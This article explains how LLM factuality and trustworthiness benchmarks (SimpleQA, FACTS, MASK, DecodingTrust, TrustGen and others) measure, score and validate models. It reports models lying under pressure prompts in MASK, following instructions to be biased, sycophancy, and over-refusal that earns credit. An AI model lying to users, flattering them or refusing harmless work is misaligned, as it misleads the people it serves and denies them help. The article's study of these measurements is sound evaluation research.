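# Factuality and trustworthiness benchmarks for large language models: what they measure and how they are validated

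## What these benchmarks test and the parts they are made of

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to write by training on a very large body of text. It can answer questions, summarise documents and hold a conversation, but some of what it writes is false. A factuality benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, with rules for marking the answers, that measures how often a model gets the facts right. Trustworthiness benchmarks also measure other properties, such as honesty, safety, fairness and privacy. Developers publish scores on these tests when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare models. Governments have also taken an interest. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, gives guidance on how outside evaluators should choose and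 run automated tests.

"Hallucination" is the usual word for a statement that a model presents as fact but that is either false or unsupported by the source it was given. Benchmarks differ on which of these faults they count. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for both.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a task and a metric, which together represent a phenomenon, the thing people want to know about. The task is what the model has to do, and the metric turns its answers into a number. People use that number to draw a conclusion about the phenomenon.

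### One question from prompt to score

SimpleQA Verified is a set of 1,000 short questions. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) made it at Google by cleaning up SimpleQA, a larger set that OpenAI had released the year before. One question is "On what day, month, and year was Algerian artist Mohammed Racim born?" The question and its reference answer, June 24, 1896, make up one item. A reference answer is also called a gold answer, label or key. The item also has tags showing that the topic is art, the answer is a date, and finding it takes neither reasoning nor several steps. The tags let the builders limit how many questions have dates as answers or sports as their topic.

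The model receives each question as a prompt, and the prompt's wording can affect how often the model abstains, meaning that it declines to answer or says it does not know. Haas and colleagues gave the models no search engine or other tool. According to *SimpleQA Verified*, the research group Epoch AI's page about its own runs of the benchmark, the group sent only the question before August 2026, and Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained 82% of the time while Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained 2% of the time. The group now adds a short instruction that calls the test a guessing game and asks for a single best guess. With this instruction, abstention fell to under 1% on average, so scores from before and after the change should not be ranked together.

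The answer comes back as free text, and a grader has to decide whether it matches the reference answer. A grader can be a person, a program that compares strings of letters, or a second language model, which goes by the name of judge or autorater. Haas and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge. It receives the question, the reference answer, the model's answer and a page of instructions with worked examples, and it returns one of three grades. Under those instructions, some invented answers to the Racim question would fare like this:

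| Invented answer | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Racim's date of birth is 24 June 1896." | Correct | It contains the whole reference answer |
| "I think 24 June 1896, but please check." | Correct | It hedges, yet commits to the right date |
| "Possibly 25 June 1896, I'm not sure." | Incorrect | A hedge does not excuse a wrong date |
| "Either 24 or 25 June 1896." | Not attempted | It commits to neither date |
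| "I don't know." | Not attempted | The model abstains |

An answer of just "1896" is harder to classify. It omits part of the reference answer but contradicts none of it, which fits the definition of "not attempted" that Wei and colleagues wrote for the original SimpleQA. However, the judge's instructions list "Malia" alone as an incorrect answer to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, and by that example "1896" would also be incorrect.

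One grade moves the share of correct answers by a tenth of a percentage point, and the metric combines all thousand. Haas and colleagues work out two percentages: *c*, the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, and *a*, the share it answered correctly among those it attempted. The headline score is their harmonic mean, known as F1:

F1 = 2*ca* / (*c* + *a*)

Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions, with *c* = 19.2 and *a* = 54.1, which gives an F1 of 28.3. GPT-4o attempted 97%, with *c* = 34.4 and *a* = 35.5, which gives an F1 of 34.9. Epoch AI reports *c* alone because it is easier to interpret. On these results, GPT-4o's lead would be 15 points in *c* instead of 7 in F1.

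### Correct, faithful, honest, calibrated

The Racim item tests factual correctness, which is whether an answer agrees with the facts. If a bridge opened in 1932, the answer "1932" is factually correct even if the model guessed.

An answer is faithful if a given source supports every claim in it, where a claim is a single statement that someone could check. If a tourist leaflet misprints the bridge's opening year as 1923 instead of 1932, a summary of the leaflet that repeats "1923" is faithful but factually wrong. If the model silently replaces it with "1932" from memory, the summary becomes correct but is no longer faithful. Which summary a user would prefer depends on the task. Someone checking what a contract says, for example, needs its actual wording, including any errors.

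*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty, which is saying what one believes. It takes a model's belief to be the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. Suppose a model answers that a certain paint contains lead whenever it is asked neutrally, but states that the paint is lead-free when told to write as the manufacturer's press officer. If the paint does contain lead, the model's belief is accurate and its statement is a lie. A different model that wrongly believes the paint is lead-free, and tells everyone so, is honest but mistaken.

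Ren and colleagues therefore compare a model's statement with its belief to measure honesty, and its belief with the truth to measure accuracy. Under their definition, a model that holds a false belief and is pressured into asserting the opposite is lying, even though its assertion is true.

Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). The prompts were written to tempt models into lying, so the results do not show how often models lie in ordinary use. But they are good evidence against treating a high factuality score as a sign of honesty.

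Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy across a set of answers. If a model answers 200 questions about birds with 75% confidence in each answer and gets 150 right, it is perfectly calibrated, even though 50 of its answers are false. A second model that also states 75% every time but gets 190 right is more accurate but worse calibrated. Wei and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. They asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, and they asked the same question 100 times to see whether more frequent answers were more often right. In both tests, confidence and accuracy rose together, but the stated percentages were consistently too high. Calibration is useful for deciding when to abstain, because a model that estimates its chances well can decline questions it would probably get wrong.

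### From memory, from a document, with a search tool

A model can get a fact from its training, from a document in the prompt, or from a search it runs while answering. Benchmarks usually test one of these sources. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) covers all three in a suite, a group of benchmarks reported together, and adds a fourth part for questions about images.

The memory part tests parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from training alone. One item is the query "kevin abstract hometown", with the reference answer Corpus Christi, Texas. Every answer in this part appears in Wikipedia, which nearly all developers are thought to train on, so a wrong answer more likely means that the model failed to recall the fact than that the fact was missing from its training data.

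In the document part, the model gets a text of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a request that can be answered from that text. In one example, the text describes robots that clean skyscraper windows, and the user asks how they work and what will happen to the people who do the job now. There is no short reference answer to match, so the judges check the response against the document and fail it if any informative claim is unsupported. A model could pass this check by writing almost nothing, so the judges also fail responses that dodge the request. For example, if the user asks for a summary of the pros and cons of wind energy based on a report on renewable energy, a response that says only that wind energy is clean but has some challenges would fail, even if the report fully supports it.

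The search part asks questions that are hard to answer in one step, such as which film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. All models use the same search engine so that differences between engines don't affect the scores.

The setting changes which model comes out ahead. These are some of the accuracy figures, in percent, that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025:

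| Model | Memory | Document | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 69.0 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 69.6 | 77.7 |
| o3 | 57.1 | 36.2 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7 | 69.9 | 60.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 62.1 | 73.2 |

Each part has different questions, so scores can only be compared within a column. OpenAI's o3 beats Gemini 2.5 Flash by 26 points on the memory part and trails it by 34 on the documents part, with margins of error of about 2 points. Allowing tools can also change what a benchmark measures. When Haas and colleagues let models use them on SimpleQA Verified, the scores were nearly perfect and no longer measured memory.

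Cheng and colleagues publish only some of their questions and keep the rest in a private split. The memory part has 1,052 public items and 1,052 private ones. They do this to limit contamination, which occurs when a model trains on the test's items or close variants of them. Contamination can raise a model's score without making it any better at new questions. Epoch AI suspects contamination in one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, on SimpleQA Verified.

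### From TriviaQA to the suites of 2025 and 2026

TriviaQA (2017) and Natural Questions (2019), two collections of factual questions, were the early standards. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) added 817 questions that invite a popular misconception. The best model tested gave truthful answers to 58% of them, against 94% for a human participant, and the largest models generally did worst. SimpleQA followed in late 2024 with 4,326 questions, mostly on obscure facts, and GPT-4o got 38% of them right. MASK, SimpleQA Verified, the FACTS suite and *HalluLens*, a collection of hallucination tests, came out in 2025. *AA-Omniscience*, also from 2025, has 6,000 questions and a scale from −100 to 100, and it deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions. Several of these benchmarks remain in use. *Thomson* (August 2026), a report on a newly trained model, includes SimpleQA Verified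 and the document part of FACTS.

Newer benchmarks replaced the older ones as those became saturated, meaning that the leading models all scored too high for the benchmark to separate them. Haas and colleagues describe TriviaQA, Natural Questions and TruthfulQA as saturated. The choice of facts is probably part of the reason. Cheng and colleagues observe that questions on popular topics are easier, and they cite earlier work showing that models have more trouble learning about things that their training text seldom mentions. As models grow, they would then learn to answer questions about well-known facts first. Ren and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA scores at first fell as models grew, then rose with still larger models.

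Benchmark builders now often make a new set harder by adversarial filtering, keeping only the questions that chosen models fail. For the memory part of FACTS, Cheng and colleagues kept a question only if five freely downloadable models all got it wrong. Such filtering keeps a benchmark hard for a limited time. SimpleQA Verified was also filtered this way, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on it rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with the company's next model, Gemini 3 Pro.

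### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. If a model answers the same 1,000 questions again tomorrow, or the judge marks the same answers twice, the score should barely change. Cheng and colleagues have the judge grade each answer in the memory part three times and take the average, which reduces some of the variation in its grading. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses the word differently. Princeton University researchers commenting on its draft guidance quote its definition of reliability as performing as required, without failure, over a given time. That definition applies to the AI system rather than the test.

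Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the property the test is meant to measure. A test can be reliable without having construct validity. For example, a grader that passed every answer longer than fifty words would give the same score each time, but the score would not measure whether the answers were true.

The gap is seldom that wide in practice, but it exists for SimpleQA. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers only short questions with a single answer, and they leave open whether models that do well on it also write long answers without errors. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models for the same facts on their own and as part of a longer request, and found systematic differences between the answers. A model may give Einstein's date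 of birth correctly when that is the whole question but get it wrong in an account of his life. A SimpleQA score is therefore better evidence of how well a model recalls single facts than of its factuality in general.

Validity is even harder to establish when people disagree about how to define the property a benchmark is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 78% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. One of their examples is "harmlessness", a common target of tests that go beyond factuality.

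## Choosing what trustworthiness is to include

"Trustworthiness", like "harmlessness", is hard to define. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025), a literature survey, collects 18 definitions of trust or trustworthiness for language models. Builders of benchmark suites usually avoid choosing a definition and instead list properties that a trustworthy model should have. They call each property a dimension, find or write tests for it, and report its score, sometimes with an average across all dimensions.

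### What the suites test

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight dimensions of trustworthiness. Five were toxicity, stereotype bias, fairness, privacy and machine ethics, which here means recognising whether an action is morally wrong. The other three were robustness to text altered to fool the model, to text unlike its training data, and to misleading worked examples in the prompt.

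To measure stereotype bias, the researchers wrote statements expressing stereotypes on 16 topics about 24 demographic groups. They asked each model whether it agreed with the statements, and gave higher scores to models that agreed less often. They tested each model under three system prompts, which are standing instructions that come before the user's message. With a neutral system prompt, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored 99 out of 100. When the system prompt told them to set aside their content rules and be biased against a particular group, GPT-3.5 scored 64 and GPT-4 scored 40. The published bias scores, 87 for GPT-3.5 and 77 for GPT-4, average all three conditions. GPT-4's lower published score therefore comes mostly from following the instruction to be biased, and is weak evidence of how it treats ordinary users.

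DecodingTrust has no dimension for truthfulness. Its closest test is a set of questions about events after the models' training data ends, where refusing to answer earns full credit. Llama 2 7B, a small open model, scores 99.8 on this test and GPT-4 scores 95.6, presumably because Llama refused to answer almost every question.

*TrustLLM* (2024) divides trustworthiness into eight dimensions: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. It tests only the first six. Transparency and accountability depend largely on what a developer discloses and who answers for harm, which is hard to find out by prompting a model. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024), a review, counts more than 30 datasets and 16 models in the benchmark.

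Several suites have since adapted the list. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presented TrustGen, which generates new test cases instead of relying on a fixed set. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) introduced MultiTrust-X, for models that take images as well as text. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) covers conversations about mental health.

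| Suite | Dimensions tested |
|---|---|
| DecodingTrust (2023) | Toxicity, stereotype bias, fairness, privacy, machine ethics, three kinds of robustness |
| TrustLLM (2024) | Truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics |
| TrustGen (2025), language models | The same six, plus advanced AI risk |
| MultiTrust-X (2025) | Truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy |
| TrustMH-Bench (2026) | Reliability, crisis identification and escalation, safety, fairness, privacy, robustness, anti-sycophancy, ethics |

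### Where the lists disagree

Fairness, privacy and some form of robustness appear in every row. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found these three to be the dominant dimensions in the field.

There is less agreement about truthfulness. *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (2025) quotes TrustLLM's definition of truthfulness as a description of trustworthiness, then tests fairness, machine ethics and two kinds of robustness. A model could do well on all four and still invent facts. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) describes a seven-part scheme that puts truthfulness under reliability and adds a category for explaining and justifying answers. Sources also disagree about which suites cover truthfulness. Huang and colleagues mark HELM, a broad evaluation from Stanford University, as not covering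 it, but *Can We Trust AI Agents?* (2024) lists accuracy and calibration among HELM's seven metrics.

Suites also differ in what they count as safety. TrustGen lowers a model's safety score for refusing harmless requests, a fault that Huang and colleagues call exaggerated safety. In TrustMH-Bench, safety means resisting prompts designed to get past a model's filters, so a model that refused everything would pass. The seven-part scheme counts leaks of private information as a safety failure, while most suites list privacy separately.

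Fairness has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues score it by how far a model's rate of favourable predictions differs between demographic groups. A model that gives everyone the same answer has no gap and scores 100, even if its predictions are useless. Four of the six small open models they tested scored 100, against 63.7 for GPT-4, and they warn that a high score can come with weaker predictions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues more generally that neither equal numbers nor high overall accuracy is enough to establish fairness.

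That survey also argues for a longer list. It separates a model's own behaviour from the security of the system around it, and considers human control, interpretability and accountability separately. *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (2026), which is about language models in education, argues instead that the right dimensions depend on where people will use the model. TrustMH-Bench illustrates this. Recognising a crisis and directing the person to help is vital in a mental health chatbot, but none of the general suites list it. The second argument seems stronger for anyone choosing a model for a known purpose, though a general list is still useful when the model's use is not yet known.

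### Scores that follow general capability

Adding a dimension gives little new information if its score mostly reflects how capable the model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked this for a range of safety benchmarks. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and commonsense reasoning, and rescaled each test to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the first principal component, the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. It accounted for 71% of the variation. If *B* is the table of rescaled scores and PC₁ the list of weights, the capability score of model *i* is

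Capability*ᵢ* = (*B* · PC₁)*ᵢ*

Finally, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher values mean a safer model. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
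|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| AdvGLUE | Coping with altered text | 0.66 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
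| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

By this measure, TruthfulQA is as closely related to general ability as the ability tests are to one another. The researchers define "safetywashing" as presenting capability gains as safety progress, and they consider around half the benchmarks they studied susceptible to it.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of property. Two common measures of calibration had very different correlations with accuracy on a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.96 for the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a model's predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. It was 0.20 for RMS calibration error, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score improves when a model gets more answers right, even if the model's confidence is no better at indicating which answers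 are wrong.

These correlations undermine the claim that a higher score shows work on safety in particular. Truthfulness is still worth measuring, because someone who wants correct answers benefits from a more accurate model whether the accuracy comes from size or from special training. The correlations were calculated across models of very different strength, from Qwen-1.5 0.5B (capability score −7.56) to Mixtral 8x22B (4.85), and could well be lower among leading models of similar ability.

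*Towards Trustworthy AI* similarly reports that, in TrustLLM, models that were better at ordinary tasks tended to be more trustworthy. But a single dimension can combine measures that rank models differently. Half of DecodingTrust's machine ethics score is accuracy on ETHICS, where GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5 by about three points. The other half measures whether a model still recognises immoral actions when a prompt tries to mislead it. Under jailbreaking prompts, GPT-4 failed to recognise them 54.5% of the time, compared with 19.9% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's overall machine ethics score was 76.6, and GPT-3.5's was 86.4.

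### Measuring honesty under pressure

Ren, Basart and colleagues recommended publishing each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability and, where possible, designing the benchmark to measure something separate from capability. Several of these researchers later built the honesty benchmark MASK.

MASK has 1,500 examples, 500 of which are private. Each is built around a proposition with a checkable answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). Ren and colleagues had people write the pressure prompts because automatically generated ones were low in quality and too similar. As an invented example, a prompt could make the model the press officer of a politician who claims to have ended poverty, then have a reporter ask whether more than 5% of Americans were poor in 2020. The prompt gives the model a reason to lie without explicitly telling it to. It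 also avoids offering new evidence, because that might change the model's belief instead of pressuring the model to contradict it.

Separately, the researchers ask the model about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. If the answer is yes or no, they add two indirect questions to check whether the belief is consistent. A judge then records which answer, if any, each response commits to, and a program compares the results. If the model consistently says that the rate was above 5% but tells the reporter it was lower, it has lied. If it tells the reporter only that the politician is proud of his record, it has evaded the question. If its neutral answers conflict, MASK doesn't count a lie, because the model has no belief to contradict.

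The six types of pressure prompt include requests to defend a falsehood the model has already told, to invent statistics, and to continue a draft that contains false claims. One type supplies the true facts in the prompt, so it doesn't need the neutral questions.

These are some of the results, in percent. "Neither" is what remains after the first two columns, and accuracy refers to the model's beliefs.

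| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 78.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 23.0 |

GPT-4o and Grok 2 were about as accurate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but lied far more often. When the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times, GPT-4o lied at least once on 63% of the examples.

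The headline honesty score is 100 minus the percentage of lies. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama model tested, has the highest score, 86.9, although it gave a plainly honest answer only 14% of the time. It usually had no stable belief or made no clear statement, neither of which counts as a lie. Such cases also affect the finding that honesty falls as models grow. When Ren and colleagues left out cases without a belief, the negative correlation between honesty and training compute weakened, and on the stricter ten-run version it disappeared. There is therefore good evidence that larger models were not more honest, but weaker evidence that they were less honest.

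To check MASK's method, the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automated results agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, after removing the pressure, whether its previous answer had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's label in 83.6% of the cases labelled as a clear lie or a clearly honest answer.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) criticizes MASK for checking only one proposition per example, which misses a model that tells the truth about that proposition and lies about something else. A judge that read the whole exchange often found lies in responses that MASK had labelled honest, so the true rates of lying may be higher than the published ones. The paper acknowledges that this matters less for comparing models, which is what MASK is mainly for.

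Later work has used MASK to evaluate other models and to test ways of making models more honest. Ren and colleagues had found that instructing Llama 2 7B to be honest and truthful raised its honesty score by 12 points. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) instead altered Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity as it wrote. Three versions of the technique raised its score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The starting figure is close to the 55.1% implied by the original MASK results for that model, which is some evidence that the score can be reproduced.

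*Lies We Can See* (2026) ran the public part of MASK on 12 models that can process images and compared their scores with how often each won a game by deceiving the other players. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty but had about average success at deception. Scores and win rates had no statistically significant relationship across the 12 models, though a sample this small could easily miss one. A tendency to lie under pressure is also different from skill at deceiving other players in a game, so one need not predict the other.

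### One score or several

Suppose a suite has five dimensions, and two models get these scores:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 90 | 70 |
| Safety | 90 | 70 |
| Fairness | 60 | 75 |
| Robustness | 60 | 75 |
| Privacy | 60 | 75 |
| **Average, equal weights** | **72** | **73** |
| **Average, first two doubled** | **77.1** | **72.1** |

With equal weights, Y wins by a point. If truthfulness and safety count double, X wins by five. A much smaller increase is enough to change the winner. If truthfulness and safety have weight *w* and the other dimensions have weight 1, X leads whenever 180*w* + 180 is greater than 140*w* + 225, which is when *w* is above 1.125. Few people could justify giving truthfulness the same weight as privacy rather than an eighth more.

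*Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) compares models made smaller by pruning, which removes some of their internal connections. One model trails another on ethics, privacy and robustness but scores higher overall, 61.4 to 58.0, because it leads on fairness, 54.5 to 29.8.

Huang and colleagues give each of TrustGen's seven dimensions equal weight, and o1-mini comes first of 19 language models with 82.75. GPT-4o is third with 82.64, and less than one extra point on any single dimension would have put it first. Without the advanced AI risk dimension, GLM-4-Plus would rise from twelfth place to first. That dimension has an outsized effect despite the equal weights because its scores range over 35 points, while those for truthfulness range over fewer than 10. The exact ranks are also doubtful because 16 of the 19 models have the same score for fairness as for privacy, which looks like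 a copying error.

Weights can also be hidden within the component scores. TrustGen's truthfulness score is the average of hallucination, sycophancy and honesty scores. Truthfulness is a seventh of the total, so hallucination makes up just under 5%, and someone who cares mainly about invented facts would learn very little from the overall score. DecodingTrust gives weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for the three parts of its privacy score, but the published scores match a plain average. The difference is only about a point for GPT-4, but it is hard to notice unless the parts are published too.

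A single score can still be justified. Seven scores for each of 19 models make 133 numbers, and most people choosing a model won't study them all. Without a total, they will probably weigh the dimensions by instinct, and developers can advertise whichever score suits them. A published formula at least lets critics see the weights and argue about them.

The main objection to averaging is that it lets strength in one area make up for failure in another. A hospital can't offset leaks of patient records with a low rate of stereotyping. It would do better to set a minimum for privacy and compare only the models that meet it. With a minimum of 65 on every dimension, model X would be excluded under any weights. TrustMH-Bench found no model that did well on all its dimensions, so strict minimums might sometimes rule out every model, but that is useful to know before deploying one.

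An overall score is easiest to defend as a rough first filter, published with the separate scores and their weights. Benchmark developers could also report how the ranking changes under other reasonable weights. If a small change in the weights puts a different model first, as in the example above, the suite has not shown that either model is more trustworthy overall.

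## Writing the questions and the reference answers

A truthfulness benchmark needs questions with known answers. Most benchmarks use short questions with short answers because these are the easiest to mark. Writing them still involves finding thousands of suitable facts, wording each question so that only one answer fits, and making sure that the reference answer is right. People did most of this work for SimpleQA. For FACTS Parametric, the part of FACTS that tests memory, a language model supplied the first answers and people checked them. For AA-Omniscience, a language model wrote the questions too.

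### Human writers

OpenAI hired people to browse the web and write the SimpleQA questions, and Wei and colleagues gave them rules about wording. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" has at least two good answers, Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin, so a writer had to ask "which city" or "which company". "When" had to become "what year" or "what date". A question about a television character's partner had to name the season, since the partner might change in the next one. Writers could not add "as of 2023" to a question whose answer might change, because Wei and colleagues thought this would make the questions contrived. The answer also had to be available by the end of 2023, so that models trained on text up to then would not be tested on later events.

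These rules make answers easy to mark and keep them valid for years. They also exclude a lot of what people ask about, such as who runs a company now or what a train ticket costs.

Each writer had to link to a page that supported the answer, then look at four answers from OpenAI's models. If none of the four was wrong, the writer had to write another question. For most of the project, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, Wei and colleagues replaced one of these with the weaker GPT-3.5, which let in slightly easier questions and made the test more informative about small models. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), describes a looser rule that covers only "most questions".

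A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer and said whether the question had a single answer that would stay the same. Wei and colleagues dropped a question if the two answers differed or if the second person saw a problem. They also required the two people's sources to include at least two different websites.

The blind second answer is a strong check, because two people are unlikely to misread a date in the same way. The two-website rule is weaker than it looks, because Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions and the second website may have copied its facts from there. The rule also excludes facts recorded on only one site, even if that site is the best authority, such as a museum's catalogue of its own collection.

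To estimate how many faulty items remained, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the finished questions. ChatGPT, acting as the grader, marked 56 of these answers as wrong, and the researchers went through them by hand:

| Cause of the mismatch | Answers |
|---|---|
| The grader had rejected a correct answer | 15 |
| The third person's answer was incomplete | 7 |
| The third person contradicted their own source | 6 |
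| The question or reference answer was faulty | 28 |

The published error estimate of about 3%, or roughly 120 questions in the full set, is based on the 28 faulty items. One question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Another asked when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve, for which history.com and Wikipedia give different answers. A third asked in which year an exhibition displayed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the car was on display there in both 2014 and 2015.

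With a sample of 1,000, chance could move the estimate by about a percentage point in either direction. The estimate is also more likely to be too low than too high, because a fault was found only if the third person disagreed with the first two. If all three relied on the same mistaken web page, the item counted as sound.

Letting writers choose their own facts also led to many questions on the same topic. The writers needed facts that a model would get wrong, and once they had found an obscure topic that worked, the quickest way to write more questions was to stay with it. Haas and colleagues, who later cleaned up the set, found 119 questions about when different Colombian municipalities were founded, and they blame the writers' incentives.

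### User questions with machine answers

Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem in FACTS Parametric by starting from questions that many users had shown interest in. Some read as if typed in a hurry, such as "who played harmonica on the rockford files theme song" (Tommy Morgan). Language models first removed questions that did not ask for one short, stable fact. Popular topics tend to be easy, so the researchers then took the least frequent topics that still qualified. The set therefore reflects real interests, but not how often people ask about each one.

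Next, Gemini 2.5 Pro used a search tool to find a provisional answer to each question, which Cheng and colleagues call a "silver" answer. They kept a question only if a Wikipedia page among the search results supported its silver answer. Then the five open-weight (freely downloadable) models tried to answer the remaining questions without search, and the researchers discarded any question for which at least one model's answer matched the silver answer.

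Finally, three people checked each remaining question and answer. They could consult the whole web and had to mark an answer inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it, nothing supported it, or the matter was in dispute. They also had to find a Wikipedia page that confirmed the fact. If a small correction would save an item, they proposed one, and a new annotator decided whether to accept it. This left 2,104 items.

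The builders asked for facts that either never change or come with a date in the question, but at least one of the questions seems to break this rule. The answer to "cristian mijares record" is 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws. Mijares is a boxer, and his record would change if he fought again.

Using a model for the first answers saves a great deal of human work, but a wrong silver answer can cause two problems. First, it can make an easy question pass as a hard one. If Gemini gives the wrong year for a treaty and one of the five open models gives the right one, the open model appears to have failed. Second, the annotators see Gemini's answer and a link before they start checking, which makes it easier to accept a plausible mistake than in SimpleQA, where the second person had to find the answer independently. Three annotators with access to the whole web should catch most of these mistakes,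 though probably not all.

Google's use of its own model to find answers may also favour Google. A question could enter the set only if Gemini 2.5 Pro had found an answer to it, and Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and second on the finished test. Cheng and colleagues tried to limit bias by using only open-weight models as the filter, so that none of the commercial models on their leaderboard helped decide which questions were hard. Haas and colleagues give them some outside support, having found that Gemini 2.5 Pro also beat GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on the original SimpleQA, where people had supplied the answers. However, SimpleQA's writers looked for questions that OpenAI's models got wrong, which may have put GPT-5 at a disadvantage. Gemini's strong recall is probably real, but neither test is neutral enough to show exactly how large its lead is.

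### Questions generated from documents

*AA-Omniscience*, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, automates more of the question writing. A program built on GPT-5 reads a document, writes questions about the facts in it, and revises or rejects those questions. People only review and validate the results. The original set had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics. The company chose these fields partly because they account for 44% of US wages.

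The documents had to be authoritative, such as a software developer's own manual, and as recent as possible. Questions about recent facts put older models at a disadvantage, but the effect should be small because fewer than 2% of the questions rely on information that first appeared in 2025.

These examples show what the program did with faulty drafts:

| Draft question | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
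| "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" | Many cases did | Now asks for a Privy Council case from 2020 |
| "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?" | Refers to an example that only readers of the document have seen | Now describes the JavaScript operation that causes the error |
| How much would the Bingham Canyon mine produce at full capacity if copper cost 70 cents a pound? | Ambiguous | Rejected |
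| On what date did someone last modify the Python 3.13 documentation? | Tests knowledge of the document, not of Python | Rejected |

The first revision shows that the program can more easily get an answer right than make sure it is the only one. The new question has a single answer only if the Privy Council, a court in London that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, decided just one such case in 2020. A document about one case can confirm that the case fits, but it can't rule out others.

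Working from a document removes one risk of the FACTS method, because the document contains the answer and the model doesn't need to search for it. Relying on a single document is also reasonable when that document settles the matter, as a statute or a software manual usually does. It is riskier for a production figure or a historical date, where checking a second website, as SimpleQA does, might reveal a disagreement.

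The paper acknowledges that GPT-5's wording might favor models from the same family. The launch results show no obvious sign of this, since GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy at 39% and Claude 4.1 Opus had the best overall score. The paper suggests making a set written by models from several companies, which would be a better test.

Automation also makes it easier to add topics and replace old questions. The topics are closer to paid work than the founding dates of Colombian towns, but not every fact in an important field is worth remembering. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place (24.8 million Btu per short ton), and another asks which version of NumPy, a programming library, first accepted a certain setting. An engineer would normally look these up. A low score on such questions is a good reason to give a model reference material, but it is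 weaker evidence that the model would be unhelpful to an engineer who already has that material.

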